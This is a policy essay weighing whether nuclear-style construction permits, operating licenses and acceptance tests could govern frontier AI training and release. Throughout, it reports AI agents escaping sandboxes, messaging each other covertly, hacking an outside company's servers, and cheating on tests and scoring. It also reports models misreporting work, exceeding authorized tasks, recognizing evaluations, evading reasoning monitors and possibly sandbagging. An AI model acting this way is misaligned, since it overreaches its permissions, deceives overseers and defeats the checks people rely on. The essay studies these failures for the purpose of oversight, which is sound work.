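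President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about securing supplies for national defense, to make developers report on large training runs without new legislation. Nobody challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Mark and Scher think the Act would be a risky basis for licensing, because Congress wrote it to increase the supply of critical goods, and licensing would restrict the release of a product.

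Courts also defer less to agencies now than when they upheld the reactor rules. The 1992 ruling on the combined license relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). An AI agency that wanted to approve training before it had complete information, as the AEC did with the construction of Fermi 1, would be much less likely to lose in court if the statute explicitly allowed it.

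Even with a statute, the agency might be too slow. The White House can take up to 90 days to review the draft of an important federal rule and up to 90 more to review the final version. Between those reviews, the public has at least 30 to 60 days to comment, and sometimes 180. Collecting the same information from ten or more companies requires a separate approval, which Mark and Scher estimate can take more than 200 days. They point out that each update to the safety requirements could start that process again.

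They want Congress to exempt the agency from White House review, public comment and the rules on collecting information. This would save a lot of time but remove most chances for outsiders to spot a mistake before a rule takes effect.

Congress would also have to specify when a developer gains a right to its license. A person who has a legitimate claim to a license can normally demand a hearing before the government takes it away, though officials may act first in an emergency. Mark and Scher warn that developers, who spend heavily before training begins, could argue that this spending gave them such a claim. They suggest licenses that lapse unless the developer renews them. Congress could also state in the statute that developers spend at their own risk, as Fermi 1's owners did.

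### What binds developers now

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of the laws in force. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, used about twice that. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. Since companies plan their computing in advance, the notice may be due before training finishes.

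The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Unlike a nuclear regulator, the Commission does not give approval at any stage, but since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers and make them restrict or withdraw a model.

The Act's effect on internal deployment is disputed. The Act exempts research, testing and development until a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Stix and colleagues note that the definition of putting into service includes supplying an AI system "for own use", so they think the duties could start when staff begin using a model in their work. But one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at its start) excludes some models that a company uses purely internally. Stix and colleagues argue that recitals can't override the articles. Until a court or the Commission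 settles this, a developer can reasonably claim that its internal use falls outside the law.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring advance approval in its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. Providers must assess whether these systems meet the rules before selling them, and in most cases they do the assessment themselves. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

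China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the Chinese public. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, regulators have treated these steps as a launch approval, and they look closely at political content. The measures do not cover models that a company trains or uses internally but does not offer to the public.

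In the US, the binding rules come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The bill addresses internal deployment more directly than the other laws described here, but it requires developers to provide information and gives the state no power to refuse deployment.

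New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, but it does not require approval of their models either.

At the federal level there is only a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reports in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but courts cannot enforce it. A company could therefore release a model that its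 auditor had found dangerous without facing a court penalty under the accord.

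## Can a training permit do what a construction permit does?

A training permit could do part of what a construction permit does. Before a training run, a regulator could check a developer's plans, its security and its list of open safety questions, much as the NRC checked TerraPower's. But the NRC can leave so many questions open because a reactor under construction holds no nuclear fuel and so can't have a nuclear accident. A model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI found in 2026.

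### A hypothetical permit

In the fictional permit below, a company called Larkfield AI wants to train a frontier model, and an agency tries to make the findings that section 50.35(a) requires before a company builds a reactor. The last column separates what the agency could verify when it signs the permit from what it would have to predict.

| Finding | Entry in the fictional permit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
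| Larkfield has described the design | Pretraining with up to 3 × 10^26 operations at one data center, then reinforcement learning on programming and research tasks. The model runs code only on isolated computers with no internet access, under constant monitoring | Evidence about the computing, the site and the safeguards. Forecast about the model's abilities |
| The missing information can reasonably wait | Larkfield will submit its plans for customers 60 days before it applies for release. It must prove that its isolation and monitoring work before reinforcement learning starts | Evidence that the postponed items matter only at release |
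| Larkfield has a research program for its open safety questions | Does the training reward cheating? Does the model behave differently when it recognizes a test? Can people still follow its reasoning? Larkfield will train a model a tenth of the size first, then test the full model at ten points during the run | Evidence that the program exists. Forecast that it will answer the questions |
| The program will settle the questions in time | All three by March 31, 2028, the latest date for finishing the run | Forecast |
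| Larkfield can train and use the model without undue risk | Up to 200 employees may use the model before release | Evidence about the isolation and monitoring. Forecast about everything else |

### What the agency could verify

Inspectors could check much of Larkfield's description. They could visit the data center, count its chips and attack the isolated computers, which developers call sandboxes, to test whether they stay isolated. The agency would have better evidence about these features than the NRC had about TerraPower's heat exchanger.

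However, a reactor's design describes the machine to be built, while a training plan describes a procedure, and nobody knows exactly what abilities the model will have until that procedure has run for a while. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on August 7 that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the level of hacking ability it calls Critical. An official writing a permit before that run could only have guessed that this might happen.

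The agency could deal with part of the problem by setting limits. An early site permit covers any reactor that stays within stated limits, and Larkfield's permit could likewise lapse if tests showed that the model had passed a stated level of ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own rules for dangerous abilities, requires safeguards for a model that reaches the Critical level during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. But that requirement begins only at the threshold, so it helps only if the company notices in time.

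The rule on missing information transfers badly to training permits. TerraPower could put off much of its fire protection because a fire in an unfueled plant can't release radioactive material. Larkfield could put off its plans for customers for a similar reason, but its isolation and monitoring have to work from the first day the model runs code. Before July 2026, OpenAI monitored many of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the hacking tests in which that month's incident took place.

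### Open questions and a date for answering them

A developer could write a sensible research program. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter article by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their users, plans to assess four claims about OpenAI's models. The claims are that training did not encourage the models to work against their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried to do so while staff were using them, and that monitors would detect any reasoning about it. Evidence can support or undermine each claim, so a regulator could reasonably accept a program built around them.

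The research is harder to do safely with an AI model than with a reactor part. TerraPower can test a heat exchanger using hot sodium and salt, without any nuclear fuel. Larkfield has to run its model to learn how it behaves, and that can cause harm even in a test. OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers during capability tests. So Larkfield's research program would need its own safety review before it started.

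The deadline is a problem too. TerraPower has about five years between its permit and its latest completion date, while a pretraining run lasts weeks or months. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that during research it could not yet fully rely on alignment, meaning training that makes a model act as people intend, to prevent harm, and that it relied heavily on security and sandboxes instead. An agency would struggle to find that Larkfield could, by March 2028, settle its question about recognizing tests. It might still find that the run would be safe even if the question stayed open, but that is the kind of finding the NRC makes before a reactor runs.

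The agency would have very little basis for predicting that people could safely use the finished model. Hans Bethe could explain in advance how low-power tests would reveal an unstable reactor, but nobody has a comparable theory for AI models. Like the AEC's advisers on Fermi 1, the agency would probably lack the information to vouch for the project.

### Models that did harm before release

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not intend to release. In many training exercises, it gave agents, which are copies of a model working on separate tasks, no internet access and no way to contact each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around both restrictions. One agent left a message for others on May 12, and another reached the internet on May 26. An OpenAI team noticed some of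 this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand its significance.

In July OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, using fewer safeguards than it does for customers to find out what the models were capable of. Agents that could not solve their tasks began looking for answers on other companies' systems. On July 11 and 12 they broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and obtained a limited amount of private data. An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems came on July 19, and the next day the company connected its agents to the break-in.

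OpenAI also let two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, investigate at the company for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unauthorized message board. The agents found a way to cheat on the tests within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scoring software accept it.

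A release license would not have covered the model most responsible for the incident, since OpenAI did not plan to release it. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model, it found that complex cheating and unauthorized communication had both become more common as the run went on, and that training had then reinforced the cheating. This suggests that tests at several points during a run could give useful warning. The evidence somewhat overstates how well such tests would work, though, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring software using what it learned from the incident.

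In September a research model reached the internet during training, even though OpenAI had tightened its controls after July. The isolation had failed again, but monitoring software flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning on October 1 after barring internet access for frontier training, NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports. METR and Redwood also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

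There had been earlier warnings. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes six incidents that OpenAI made public in September. In two of them, unreleased models uploaded files to the internet without being told to. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, though some involved less dangerous behavior, such as faking results.

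These reports show that models can act on outside systems before release, but not how often they do, because companies find only what they look for. The reports also provide little evidence about theft, the other danger a permit would have to cover. A model's weights are a file, and someone who breaks into the company could copy it at any time after training has made the weights useful.

### Where fuel loading belongs

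It makes more sense to match AI and reactors by when each becomes dangerous. Comparing training to construction puts the July incident in the construction phase, when a reactor is harmless.

| Reactor | Frontier model | Danger that begins |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring concrete | Building a data center and collecting data | Only the ordinary risks of such work |
| Receiving nuclear fuel | Pretraining produces weights worth copying | Theft |
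| First chain reaction, at low power | The model first runs code or uses other tools, in training or in tests | The model can act on outside systems |
| Raising the power in steps | Larger reinforcement learning runs and wider use by staff | Larger failures, and misuse by employees |
| Selling electricity | Release | Misuse by customers or the public |

During ordinary pretraining, the model has no tools, so it can't break into anything. The agency should therefore focus mainly on security at that stage, much as a reactor builder needs separate approval to receive fuel. A construction permit is a fair model for the rest of the plan because most other questions can wait.

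The agency's decision before the model first uses tools would be more like an operating license, because the agency would have to judge whether the safeguards exist and work. Larkfield might test the model with tools before pretraining ends, so the requirement should depend on what the model can do to other systems rather than on what the company calls the phase.

Congress would have to define the start of training carefully, since companies train models almost continuously. The NRC's definition of construction in Part 53 could serve as an example. It covers activities such as driving piles and placing concrete for equipment that matters to safety, security or emergencies (eCFR). An AI law could similarly exempt small experiments but cover any large run in which a model executes its own code.

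The agency could then allow the work in steps, as the NRC can let a new reactor run at no more than 1 percent of full power. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. It reported great cost and delay, but unlike a reactor builder, it could stop without abandoning a half-built plant.

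However, a reactor at 1 percent power produces dangerous material at 1 percent of the full rate, and engineers can calculate the consequences of an accident. Training a model a tenth of the size does not reduce the danger by any known amount. The smaller model may lack the ability that makes the larger one dangerous. Larkfield's small run would be a useful rehearsal for its monitoring and isolation, but it would be weak evidence about how the full model would behave.

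### Reactor permits also rested on incomplete knowledge

Supporters of training permits can reply that reactor regulators did not wait for complete knowledge either. The AEC approved Fermi 1 although its own advisers could not vouch for the design, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. The NRC kept this approach when it wrote Part 53. Under 10 C.F.R. § 53.1333, a company can start building while research on safety features continues.

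This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a regulator must know what a model will be able to do before permitting its training. It also helps explain why a list of open questions is useful even without answers, because the developer has to admit what it doesn't know and the regulator can decide which questions are urgent.

But Fermi 1 posed no danger to anyone while it had no fuel. Larkfield's agency can use the same excuse for not knowing how the model will behave only until the model starts using tools. From then on, not knowing is a reason for stricter isolation, or for not starting.

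Refusal also has different consequences for a model than for a reactor. If the NRC refuses to license a finished reactor that has never run, the owner is left with a plant that contains no dangerous radioactive material. If an agency refuses to let Larkfield use its model, the weights still exist and someone has to guard or delete them. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model most responsible for the July incident. An agency that relied on refusing permission after training would need the power to order such a quarantine.

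### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, propose that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would put a safety decision close to the point where the danger begins. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

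The proposal moves the safety case earlier than usual. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), for example, treats a safety case as an argument for deploying a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already included decisions to develop a system, and a leading developer adopted that idea in 2026 after the behavior of its own models showed why it was necessary.

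The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of safeguards. For alignment, people and AI agents would look for training tasks that accidentally reward cheating. Developers would also track whether a model recognizes when it is being tested, and set thresholds that block the run. The software that grades the model would not have access to its step-by-step reasoning, because training might otherwise teach the model to hide it.

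The second group covers containment. Developers would repeatedly attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model, subject to a safety analysis, and keep records that nobody can alter. The third group covers live monitoring. An urgent alert would go to a person on call, and the run would pause automatically if nobody responded in time. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

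This is a better model for Larkfield's second approval than section 50.35(a). It requires safeguards to be in place when the run starts or continues, and developers can test them. A developer could also apply it several times during one run, which suits a model whose abilities change during training.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they leave out theft during pretraining and use by staff. OpenAI has separate rules for some of this. Since the July incident, it has described three stages (research, use by employees and use by outsiders), with a safety review before a model moves to the next one. It also required an alignment evaluation of Astra before wider use inside the company. But its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it manages the risks covered by California's law and the EU AI Act, applies only in some cases to internal use.

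OpenAI has since suggested a further trigger for review. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on the site ai-today.org, the company wants developers to show that they have adequate safeguards at successive capability thresholds. One measure would be perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Developers can measure this during pretraining, so it could prompt a review before a model uses any tools. OpenAI has not settled the thresholds or how a developer would pass the first check.

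### Who would judge the safety case

Under the guidelines, OpenAI would judge itself. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜淑情, gives the fullest account of the process, in Chinese. After the training team finishes its safety case, another employee looks for flaws and separately assesses the risk in a dissent report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case, and OpenAI takes this into account in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

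On paper, some of this is stricter than reactor licensing. The dissent report guarantees criticism even when no outsider objects, which the Kemmerer hearing did not. Individuals can also veto a model, while no single NRC commissioner can veto a permit. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model. The AEC had a milder version of this conflict of interest when it both promoted and licensed Fermi 1.

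OpenAI's record in 2026 gives reason to worry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report, describes two employees who raised concerns with executives months before the July incident. The executives told them tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the company could release its models on time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that models were getting out of their test environments. The company acknowledges that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

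In-house review also depends on employees who feel free to object. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases program. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, but either way the next employee to write a dissent report will know about the dismissals.

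Independent assessors could help. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments will cover models during training and internal use. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

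The July investigation shows why the terms matter. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. That left out May and June, when agents first got around the restrictions during training. METR now wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with permission to run the models and analyze the training data.

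A government agency could start from the same safety cases, dissent reports and assessors, and add the power to block a training run the company wants. It would have to work much faster than the NRC. Two months passed between the first message one OpenAI agent left for others and the break-in at Hugging Face, about as long as the NRC took to check that TerraPower's application was complete. An agency that decided only once, before such a run, would miss most of what mattered, so it would need inspectors inside the company who could see the monitoring and order a pause.

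## Can a finished AI model be refused a license, or approved by tests fixed in advance?

An agency could refuse a finished AI model more easily than the NRC could refuse a finished reactor, because the developer would lose less. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped a release planned for October, and seven weeks later it was selling a replacement. Tests fixed in advance, the main idea of the combined license, would work less well for AI because they can only sample what a model does, models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and developers update their models every few weeks.

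### The release OpenAI gave up

On September 28 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behavior than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks people had authorized without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

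GPT-6.1 was better than its predecessor in other ways. It gave up on tasks less often, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain found it difficult to keep a model within its limits while still getting it to push through obstacles.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI kept the base model and hoped to build later versions of GPT-6 on it. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, but it is unclear how much of the withheld model went into Astra.

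Shoreham's owner agreed to sell the finished plant, which had cost about $5.5 billion, for one dollar. An idle reactor earns nothing, and its owner still pays interest on it. OpenAI, by contrast, kept selling GPT-6 Astra while it worked on the replacement. OpenAI lost some of the post-training that had shaped GPT-6.1 and, at most, seven weeks of sales of a better model.

The loss would be larger if the fault lay in the base model, because the developer might have to repeat the pretraining. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models of 2024 at more than $100 million and projected that a single model would cost $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held. A company that releases several models a year can absorb that cost more easily than Seabrook's lead owner, which went bankrupt, could absorb the wait for a license.

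Justice Douglas's argument about momentum is weaker for AI, at least where it concerns money already spent. The pressure on an AI agency would come mainly from competition. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. A developer in that position might fight a two-month delay as hard as a utility would fight a license refusal.

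OpenAI also decided for itself to withhold GPT-6.1. It set the standard, judged whether the model met it and could have changed its mind at any time. It had reasons to look careful, since a Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on rogue AI agents that week and Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June. An agency refusing a license would have to make a formal finding and defend it in court, possibly with the burden of proof. The case shows that a developer can afford to withhold a model, but it is much weaker evidence that an agency could make an unwilling developer do so.

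OpenAI did not withhold GPT-6.1 for being too capable, either. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the earlier GPT-6 Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released that model anyway, with stronger protections. Similarly, the NRC licenses reactors that would all be dangerous without their safeguards. A release license for AI would therefore depend mostly on safeguards, and the agency issuing it would probably respond to a weak application by requiring fixes, as the NRC usually did.

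### Release in steps

Developers already release models in stages, a little like power ascension. On its first day, GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organizations. OpenAI planned to add paying ChatGPT customers and programmers who use its API over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

The company also held back some of the model's abilities at launch. Customers could use it for defensive work such as checking code for security flaws, but not for creating exploits. OpenAI planned to allow more of this work later for trusted users in a program called Daybreak, as Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports. For GPT-6.2, it planned to give the most permissive cybersecurity settings only to a smaller group that it approves separately, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary that quotes OpenAI's safety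 report at length.

OpenAI releases only some of its models in stages. It gave GPT-6 to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users in October, but at first offered a version of GPT-6.2 for everyday conversation only to paying customers, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*.

Giving some abilities only to people the developer has checked is a closer parallel to running a reactor at low power than limiting the number of users is. Low power limits how much radioactive material the reactor makes, and restricting abilities limits how much harm each user can do. Letting in 1 percent of users would cut the risk of deliberate misuse to 1 percent of its full level only if criminals were spread evenly among users, and a criminal can buy a subscription on the first day.

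Small groups are more useful for finding accidents. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of every 100,000 tasks. A first group that gives it 1,000 tasks has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. After 300,000 tasks, the chance is about 95 percent. An agency could therefore set the length of each step by the number of tasks people have completed, and decide beforehand which results would stop the release. Such rules could help prevent decisions like the one at Fermi 1, where the operators restarted their reactor after two warnings without having found the cause.

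All of this assumes that the developer can withdraw access. If it publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies. A regulator can sometimes recover a physical product, but even that may take too long. In 1937 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect a poisonous medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide. According to *Certified Safe*, more than 100 people had died by the time they had collected all that was left.

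If an agency approved interface access and publication of the weights separately, as Mark and Scher discuss, it could require months of trouble-free use through the interface before allowing publication. Some harms would still appear only after publication, because people who hold the weights can remove the developer's safeguards.

### Two years against a few weeks

TerraPower waited almost two years for its construction permit at Kemmerer, even though the staff finished their review early. The Union of Concerned Scientists worried about the timeline, according to *Feds greenlight TerraPower nuclear construction in southwest Wyoming* (Tan, 2026). The review of the Clinch River reactor took 14 months (NRC, 2026).

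Frontier AI developers work much faster. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes OpenAI as releasing new models "at breakneck speed". With each model, the company publishes a system card, which reports on the model and its safety tests, or adds to an earlier card. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) within six weeks.

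| Date in 2026 | OpenAI model | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | New system card |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Appendix to the Astra card |
| October 7 | Updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Separate card |
| October 26 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Addendum to the Astra card |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | New system card |

Only 75 days separate the first and last rows, three weeks more than the NRC needed just to check that TerraPower's application was complete.

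While a slow decision costs a reactor owner interest, it costs an AI developer most of the model's value, because a better model will soon replace it. A year-long review would therefore amount to a refusal. Slow reviews of updates could also make the public less safe, because people would keep using a worse version in the meantime. In OpenAI's own tests, for example, the GPT-6.2 version for everyday conversation invented facts less often than the one it replaced and better resisted jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules.

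Slowing developers down may be part of the point of licensing, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a slower pace in September. A government that wants a slower pace should choose one deliberately, since the length of a paperwork queue has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

Drug regulation is a precedent for giving the agency a deadline. A 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to block an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, according to *Certified Safe*. A 60-day review would just fit between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

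The NRC could make its final findings at Vogtle in about a week partly because the license already contained the criteria. An AI agency that wanted to decide as quickly would probably have to set its criteria in advance too.

### An acceptance test for a model

An AI version of the ITAAC in a combined license might look like the following entry for Larkfield AI, the fictional company that applied for a training permit.

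| Design commitment | Test | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The model stays within the permissions its user gives it | Give the release version, with the tools and safeguards customers will have, 3,000 tasks that it can't finish without exceeding its permissions. The agency draws the tasks at random from a pool Larkfield has not seen | The model exceeds its permissions in none of the 3,000 tasks |

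The number 3,000 comes from a short calculation. Suppose the model really does exceed its permissions in 1 of every 1,000 such tasks. Its chance of getting through one task properly is 0.999, and its chance of getting through *n* independent tasks is 0.999^*n*. For 3,000 tasks, this comes to just under 5 percent. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would therefore pass less than one time in 20. Statisticians would say that a pass shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. (The exact minimum is 2,995 tasks.)

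After *n* tasks without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. At that speed, with 100 copies running at once, the testing would take the following times.

| Tasks without a failure | Failure rate is below about | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
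| 30 | 1 in 10 | 40 minutes |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 hours |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 2.3 years |

So the agency could practically test for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but not 1 in a million unless it used far more computers or much shorter tasks. Even 1 in 1,000 is a loose standard for a popular product. If customers gave the model a million such tasks a day, it could exceed its permissions up to 1,000 times a day and still meet the criterion.

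The shortcut also helps in interpreting the results developers publish. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards customers get, did so in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0 percent. This is a large improvement, but how far the true rate could be above zero depends on the number of cases tested. With no failures in 100 cases, for example, it could still be as high as 3 percent.

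### Passing and failing by luck

A criterion of no failures can reject models that are much better than the standard requires. A model that exceeds its permissions in only 1 of 10,000 tasks is ten times better than the standard, yet it has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tasks. If the license contained ten such entries, a model that good on all of them would have about a 95 percent chance of failing at least one. The two Vogtle reactors had hundreds of entries each, and an AI license with that many could stop nearly every release.

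The solution is to run more trials and allow a few failures. With 10,000 tasks and up to four failures allowed, a model that fails 1 in 1,000 tasks would pass only 3 percent of the time, and a model that fails 1 in 10,000 would be rejected less than 1 percent of the time.

Retesting causes the opposite problem. A pump that delivers too little water will give about the same result when tested again. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of passing the original 3,000-task test on each attempt, and after 14 attempts it is more likely than not to have passed at least once. An agency would have to count every attempt, including those on slightly changed versions of the model, and ask for more evidence after each failure.

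Larkfield could also pass by making the model give up on every difficult task, since it would then never exceed its permissions. GPT-6.1, by contrast, was more persistent than its predecessor and worse at staying within its limits. The license would need a second entry on how often the model completes tasks it is permitted to do.

### Known physics and sampled behavior

A reactor test mostly checks that the equipment on site matches the design engineers analyzed. The physics is known, so if a pump delivers 500 gallons a minute at one pressure, engineers can calculate what it will deliver at a slightly lower pressure without testing it there.

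No theory predicts how a model will handle one task from how it handled others, so the 3,000 trials are nearly all the evidence there is, and the result applies only to tasks like those in the pool. The trials also have to be independent. If Larkfield's test consisted of 100 small variations on each of 30 situations, and all the variations on a situation turned out the same way, it would contain only 30 independent trials. A perfect score would then show only that the model fails in fewer than about 1 in 10 situations.

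Tests can miss faults in reactors too, so the difference is one of degree. A diesel generator that has started ten times may not start the eleventh time, and testing whether the switches worked would not have exposed Vogtle's misplaced cables. But engineers usually know which conditions matter to a pump, whereas a small change in a task's wording can change what a model does.

A perfect score can be meaningless if the test conditions are wrong. The maker of Elixir Sulfanilamide tested it before sale only for flavor, appearance and fragrance. The usual remedy is to make tests resemble real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes forecasting misbehavior with a simulation based on the company's internal Codex traffic. This should be much more realistic than invented puzzles, though customers will do things that OpenAI's staff do not.

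### Models that recognize tests

Realistic tasks help less if the model can still tell it is being tested. OpenAI reports in the GPT-6.2 system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra already recognized many tests, sometimes without showing it in its reasoning.

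Suppose a model exceeds its permissions in 1 of every 100 real tasks, ten times as often as the 3,000-task entry tolerates. Suppose it also recognizes 99 percent of test tasks and stays within its permissions whenever it does. It will then fail only about 1 in 10,000 test tasks and pass a 3,000-task test about 74 percent of the time. To get 3,000 trials that the model did not recognize, the agency would need about 300,000 trials. If the model recognized every test, no number of trials would be enough. The agency would not know which of these situations it was in, because the model may recognize some tests without showing it.

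Tests of dangerous abilities have a related weakness, because a model can pass them by performing badly. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2's biological abilities had changed little since GPT-6, with some scores slightly lower. Two outside evaluators got different results: Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Mowshowitz suspects that the model detected it was being tested and held back, which researchers call sandbagging. His evidence is thin, since the tests may have measured different things. Either way, an agency that had chosen one of these tests in advance would have largely determined the result without knowing it.

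Some of a developer's safeguards are much more like the pump. An agency could require a person to look at every urgent alert within five minutes, and check this by setting off false alarms at random times. It could require the developer to cut off any customer within an hour, and time how long that takes. Inspectors could attack the computers meant to isolate the model, although passing that test would show only that those inspectors had failed to break the isolation. These tests check equipment and staff, so they work even if the model can recognize a test, as long as the staff don't know when to expect one. Entries like these would transfer best from reactor licensing to AI.

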